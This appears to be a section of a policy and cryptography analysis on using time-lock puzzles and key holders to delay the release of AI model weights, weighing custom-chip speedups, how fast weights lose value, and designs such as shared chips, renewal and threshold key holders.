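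A government that wanted the weights of a leading model would probably find it cheap to open the lock early with a custom chip. In Shang and Chen's model, an attacker compares the value of early knowledge with the cost of running its machine for time *T*/*r*. A longer delay can make the attack unprofitable if machine rental is the main expense, but it adds little to the cost of an attack with a custom chip, where nearly all the money goes into development. A $30 million chip with *r* = 13 that is ready at the handover gives the state 4.6 years of early access, at about $6.5 million per year.

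The lock opens well before five years in every row of the table, and this doesn't depend on the exact value of *r*, since changing *r* from 13 to 50 moves the date by one to seven months. The lock would last the full five years only if the state had no chip in that time, failed to improve on the 2019 FPGA, or started late. The exact opening date is much less certain, because each year of delay in getting the chip postpones the opening by eleven months or more.

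Choosing a *t* that would hold is harder than showing that this one would not. To last until year *T* against a chip that arrives after *D* years, the lock must contain

*D* + *r*(*T* − *D*) years

of work for the reference machine. If the chip is ready at the handover, this is 65 years for *r* = 13 and 250 years for *r* = 50. A supplier that chooses 65 loses its lead after 1.3 years if the true value is 50. If it chooses 250 and the true value is 13, the recipient waits 19 years. An uncertainty that shifts the opening of the original lock by a few months thus becomes an uncertainty of many years once the supplier tries to compensate for it.

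The true value of *r* could also be outside the range. Herold and colleagues say in their statement on MinRoot that researchers have hardly explored how far massive parallelism can speed up basic calculations, because it wastes so much hardware, and that they lack the experience to judge the effect. A state might accept that waste. If *r* were 150 and the chip was ready at the handover, the original lock would open 12 days later. If the chip arrived 1.5 years after the handover, the lock would open soon afterwards, only slightly earlier than with *r* = 50. But a lock set to withstand *r* = 50 for five years would fail after 20 months.

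Gwern reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, suggested measuring solving speed by publishing several time locks that each contain the key to a large sum of cryptocurrency. Solvers would have a reason to open them as fast as possible, and the dates on which the money moved would set an upper limit on how long the work had taken. This would give the supplier a much better lower limit for *r* than a test on its own computers. But a state that had spent $30 million on a chip to read a rival's model early would be foolish to reveal the chip by claiming the money.

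## Choosing terms for time-locked AI weights

If a state with a custom chip opens a five-year lock in the first few months, the supplier loses the lead it meant to protect and the time it had counted on to prepare for others running the model without its controls. The state gains a leading model years before the agreed date and doesn't have to tell anyone. Recipients with ordinary machines still have years or decades of squaring left. The state could sell them the key or let them use the model, but then they would depend on the state instead of the supplier. How much each party gains or loses depends on what the weights are still worth when the lock opens.

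### How fast the weights lose their value

Once anyone can download an equally good model, locked weights have little commercial value. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model, using an index that combines many benchmarks. When it required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. Its previous analysis, in October 2025, had found a lag of three months.

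The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and that closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the lag nearly eight months rather than four.

Even eight months is short compared with a five-year lock. If OpenAI had locked GPT-4's weights for five years when it released the model in March 2023, they would become readable in March 2028. GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch AI's index, and by the end of 2024 anyone could download DeepSeek-V3, which scores 133. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that recent open models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

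The supplier loses the most money from an early opening if the recipient's chip is ready at the handover and opens the lock within five months. If the lock opens after a year and a half, free models will probably have caught up, and the supplier loses little. For the same reason, a recipient that waits the full five years gets little of commercial value. A lock that protects only a commercial lead should therefore last months rather than years.

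This assumes that developers keep releasing strong open models. If governments banned these releases, or developers kept their best models private, locked weights would hold their value for longer.

### Capabilities that stay dangerous

An old model can still do harm after it has lost its customers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, still found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six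 to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

AISI describes this lag as preparation time, because defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have anything similar without safeguards. Once similar models' weights are released, anyone who has them can remove the safeguards, and nobody can withdraw the copies. AISI calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". A supplier that locks weights for safety reasons wants to extend the preparation time. If a lock meant to last five years opens after five weeks, defenders get only those five weeks.

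Preparation removes only some of the danger. A security hole is harmless once everyone has installed the fix, but some weaknesses return with every update. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 each. A model with this ability stays dangerous as long as developers publish fixes before users receive them. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) also mentions biological capabilities, which software updates do nothing to counter.

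If equally dangerous open models already exist, opening the weights early adds little harm. But governments might keep such models closed, and then the locked file could be the first copy to escape their control. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber capability that two closed models made in April 2026.

A lock meant to protect safety may therefore have to last much longer than one meant to protect profit, and long locks are the hardest to calibrate. If a capability will still be dangerous in twenty years, the supplier should consider whether to promise the weights at all, because even a perfect lock only delays the handover.

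### An early solver is hard to catch

The parties could agree not to solve the puzzle faster than some fixed speed, but inspectors could hardly enforce this. The solver may be a single FPGA board that draws tens of watts, about as much as a laptop. Jane Street uses FPGAs for ordinary trading systems, so owning such a board does not prove a violation. The machine needs no internet connection, and its operator can carry the latest remainder out of the building on a sheet of paper. Inspectors who look for secret AI training by checking power use, cooling equipment or large chip orders would miss this machine.

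Building a custom chip leaves more traces, because the state needs engineers, design software and a factory. A foreign factory might notice that a chip was designed to multiply very long numbers quickly. But encryption chips do that too, and a state with its own factory would not have to order abroad.

A squaring machine would not in itself be a violation, because the recipient is supposed to be squaring from the first day. The recipient could show inspectors a slow machine and report a correct remainder every month while running a faster one elsewhere. The supplier might eventually notice somebody using the model, but a state that ran it only in its own data centres could hide its use for a long time.

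### The supplier can shorten a lock but not lengthen it

A supplier that learns of a faster chip after the handover can't add squarings to the puzzle, because the recipient already has everything it needs to open the file. The recipient can ignore a longer replacement puzzle and keep working on the old one. If the supplier asks for the file back, it has to trust the recipient to destroy every copy of the original puzzle, which takes up less than a kilobyte.

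Nobody can correct a lock that is too short, but a willing supplier can shorten one that is too long by releasing the key or revealing a later number in the chain. In the toy lock, telling the recipient that the eighth remainder is 31 leaves two squarings instead of ten.

### A larger *t*

This is the best argument for setting *t* high. A high *t* is also the simplest remedy, since it needs no committee or new hardware. But a lock that could withstand a custom chip for five years would take the 2019 FPGA 65 to 250 years to open. A recipient without a custom chip would then have little more than the supplier's promise.

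The supplier can reduce this dependence by releasing remainders on a schedule. Suppose it sets the lock to last five years against a chip with *r* = 10, which makes fifty years of work for the FPGA. At the end of each year, it publishes the remainder another ten FPGA-years along the chain. A state with an *r* = 10 chip gains nothing, because it has just computed the same number itself, but an FPGA owner can skip ahead. If the supplier stops after the third release, the FPGA owner has 20 years of squaring left instead of 47. That is still a long wait, but the supplier can't take back what it has published, so the recipient depends on the supplier less each year.

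The supplier can compute these remainders at the handover, before it erases the primes. It then has to guard them, because a thief who stole the fourth remainder could skip the first four fifths of the chain.

Giving weak recipients a shorter chain than strong ones is risky, though it looks fairer. Every file contains the same weights, so a state with a fast chip would only have to buy or steal the copy with the shortest chain.

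### A fast chip for everyone

The blockchain projects' plan to supply everyone with a fast chip could also work for locked weights. The VDF Alliance says its goal is to produce open-source designs that the blockchain community can manufacture and use.

Suppose the parties build a chip that takes 5 nanoseconds per squaring, give it to every recipient, and set a five-year lock for that speed. Even a recipient with no chip industry can then open the lock on time. A state with a secret 1.3-nanosecond chip can open it after 1.3 years, whereas it could open a lock set for the FPGA in five weeks. If the shared chip takes 2 nanoseconds and the five-year lock is set for that speed, the state needs more than three years. A faster shared chip therefore helps the supplier without making weak recipients wait longer, which a larger *t* alone can't do.

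Chia has shown that a company can distribute such chips, although its own are for class groups. It took applications from buyers and sold the chips singly or in sets of three, which are noticeably faster. The rollout added a dozen countries to its network. Chia considers open hardware designs very important for security, since someone with a much faster secret machine could attack the network.

Ethereum's experience is less encouraging. Herold and colleagues explain that honest users need high-end custom chips, because otherwise an attacker could easily be much faster. MinRoot's designers wanted to limit an attacker's advantage to a factor of two, but researchers found an attack on MinRoot in three days. For now, the team no longer recommends delay functions for Ethereum, though it notes that RSA squaring had received more scrutiny than MinRoot. Even so, an attacker with a twofold speed advantage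 would open a five-year lock after two and a half years, and one with a tenfold advantage, the example Supranational gives, would open it after six months.

A recipient might also distrust a chip made by the supplier. The recipient can test the chip's speed and results on the first day, but would have trouble finding a hidden circuit that stops it in the fourth year. An open design solves this only for recipients that can have the chip made by someone they trust. The chip must also exist before the handover, so the first agreement might have to wait several years. A chip that can load any modulus would also work for later locks.

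### One solver run jointly

The parties could instead run one fast machine together, so that recipients with slow hardware don't need their own. Bentham's Gaze reports that in tests of a system for hiring faster solvers, clients saved 99% of their computation on up to 10,000 puzzles. The blockchain program that manages the arrangement cost as little as 0.2 cents per puzzle. The tests did not include a chain lasting years, but recipients could check a long chain with proofs like Pietrzak's.

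The country that hosts the machine could switch it off. But if the operators publish the latest remainder every day, another party can continue the chain elsewhere and lose at most a day's work. Daily publication would also make the machine's speed public, which would help the supplier set the next lock.

But a joint machine can't stop anyone from running a private one. If every recipient has a copy of the puzzle, a state with a faster chip can still open it first. The parties could keep the puzzle inside the joint machine, but they would have to guard the machine for years, and whoever controlled it could withhold the answer. Sequential squaring would then have no advantage over storing the key in the machine.

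### Short locks, renewed

A supplier of weights could also avoid long forecasts by using a series of short locks, making each one only when it is due and setting it for the fastest hardware known at the time. Rivest and colleagues give the example of a homeowner who hands the bank a series of encrypted mortgage payments, one of which becomes readable each month. The bank receives the whole series at once, however, so the last payments still need a long forecast.

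Shorter locks don't help much with a single model. If the agreed date is five years away and the supplier waits until the start of the fifth year to hand over a one-year lock, the recipient has only a promise for the first four years. Splitting the key into five parts and locking one part each year makes no difference, because the supplier can still withhold the last part. A shorter final lock limits how much of its lead the supplier can lose, but leaves the recipient dependent on the supplier for longer.

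Renewal works better with a succession of models. If the supplier hands over its newest model every six months, locked for six months, the weights are still worth something when they open, and the recipient keeps the models it already has if the supplier stops renewing. At the 2019 FPGA's speed, each lock needs about 2.4 × 10^14 squarings, three times as many as LCS35. If a state starts developing a custom chip at the first handover and needs three and a half years, seven locks will have opened by the time the chip is ready. A chip with *r* = 13 then opens each new lock in two weeks, and one with *r* = 50 does it in less than four days.

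The supplier can then lose up to six months per model, which may be most of its lead. It can make the next lock longer or stop renewing, but only if it finds out how fast the recipient can open the locks. A recipient that wants more models has a strong reason to hide this. Renewal also appeals to the supplier because it is free to stop, but the recipient wanted protection against the supplier stopping.

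### Holders who release a key on a date

Rivest and colleagues advised using trusted agents where timing must be precise, and perhaps reserving puzzles for delays of less than about a month. In their scheme, anyone can compute all of an agent's earlier secrets from its latest one, so a reader who misses the release can still open the file later. In a variant where agents publish a separate key for each day, the keys for fifty years take up 3.6 megabytes.

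*Decentralized Release of Self-emerging Data using Smart Contracts* (2019) also considers puzzles unsuitable when data must appear at a precise time, and *Send Message to the Future?* (2024) describes key holders as more accurate than puzzles if the holders are honest and active.

The League of Entropy is the best working example. According to drand (2023), the project behind the League's software, 18 organisations ran more than 21 computers when the timelock service started, and more than half of these computers had to cooperate to release a key. Each release time has a number, which the computers jointly sign when that time comes. The signature is the decryption key for every file locked to that time (*tlock*, 2023).

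One of the League's networks, fastnet, lasted less than a year. Romailler (2023) reports in *fastnet is being sunset, long live quicknet* that the League launched it on 1 March 2023 and later learned that its signatures didn't comply with a new technical standard. This was not a security problem, but running a corrected network alongside the old one would have almost doubled the load on the members' computers. The League voted to stop fastnet in December and delete the key pieces, so files locked to a later date would never open. It didn't know who the affected users were and couldn't contact them, but it advised them to lock their files again on the new network.

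Someone who still has the original file can do that. But with locked weights, only the supplier has the original, so the recipient would again depend on the supplier's goodwill.

In preparation for the shutdown, the League also planned to reduce fastnet from 21 computers, of which 11 had to cooperate, to 14, of which 8 had to. This would let eight computers open files early and seven block a release, each of which had previously taken eleven. An agreement about weights would therefore have to specify who can change the holders and the threshold. The institutions can change too. Protocol Labs was spinning off the drand team after four years as a separate company, Randamu, according to drand's *fastnet sunsetting dates are set*. League of Entropy's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance* includes work planned for the last quarter of 2026, seven years after the League began.

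For AI weights, the parties would probably choose their own holders. Suppose there are nine, with three friendly to the supplier, three to the recipient and three neutral. If any five can release the key, the recipient's friends need two neutral holders to open the file early, and the supplier's friends need two to block it. If seven must agree, the supplier's friends can block the release alone. If three are enough, the recipient's friends can open the file on the first day. Gwern points out that adding a second group that must act after the first gives each group a veto, so it doesn't solve the problem.

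### Combining holders with a puzzle

A combination can protect against some of the failures of holders and puzzles, depending on whether opening the file requires both or only one.

To require both the puzzle and the holders, the supplier splits the key into two random-looking numbers that add up to it. In the toy lock, it could split the key 200 into 140 and 60, put 140 behind the puzzle and give 60 to the holders. The recipient needs both numbers, so the file opens on the later of the two dates. To accept either, the supplier puts the whole key behind the puzzle and also gives it to the holders, so the file opens on the earlier date.

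The table shows what happens to a five-year lock set for the 2019 FPGA.

| Holders release their part | Recipient solves the puzzle | Both required | Either accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time, after 5 years | After 5 years (FPGA) | 5 years | 5 years |
| On time, after 5 years | After 5 weeks (*r* = 50) | 5 years | 5 weeks |
| On time, after 5 years | After 100 years (desktop) | 100 years | 5 years |
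| Early, after 1 year | After 5 years (FPGA) | 5 years | 1 year |
| Early, after 1 year | After 5 weeks (*r* = 50) | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| Never | After 5 years (FPGA) | Never | 5 years |

Requiring both the puzzle solution and the holders' cooperation protects the supplier, because a fast chip can't open the file without the holders. But it also lets the holders keep the file from the recipient forever. Accepting either one protects the recipient if holders go missing, but lets someone with a fast solver open the file early even if the holders are honest. A large quantum computer would defeat both arrangements if the holders used the League's system, because neither the puzzle nor, according to drand's documentation, the League's encryption is quantum-resistant.

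A possible compromise is to accept either but make the puzzle much longer. The holders release the key after five years, and the puzzle is only a backup in case they fail. If the supplier sets *t* to withstand *r* = 50 for five years, no chip in the plausible range opens the file early. If the holders disappear, a state with *r* = 13 can still open it after 19 years. The backup is worthless to a recipient with only an FPGA, which would need 250 years. The supplier still has to trust the holders not to collude.

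Blockchain developers considered a similar backup for generating random numbers, in which a committee could allow an easier calculation if nobody finished the delay function in time. A participant in *Verifiable delay functions and attacks* objected that the fastest solver could compute both results and choose the one it preferred. This isn't a problem for locked weights, because both routes lead to the same key.

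The supplier could also encrypt the puzzle itself and let the holders release it, so nobody could start squaring until they did. The puzzle could then be as short as Rivest and colleagues recommended. For a five-year lock, the holders would release a one-month puzzle a month before the agreed date. An FPGA owner would finish on time, while a chip with *r* = 13 would need a little over two days and one with *r* = 50 about 15 hours. If the holders kept to the schedule, the supplier could lose at most a month of its lead, but the weights would depend on the holders for the other 59 months.
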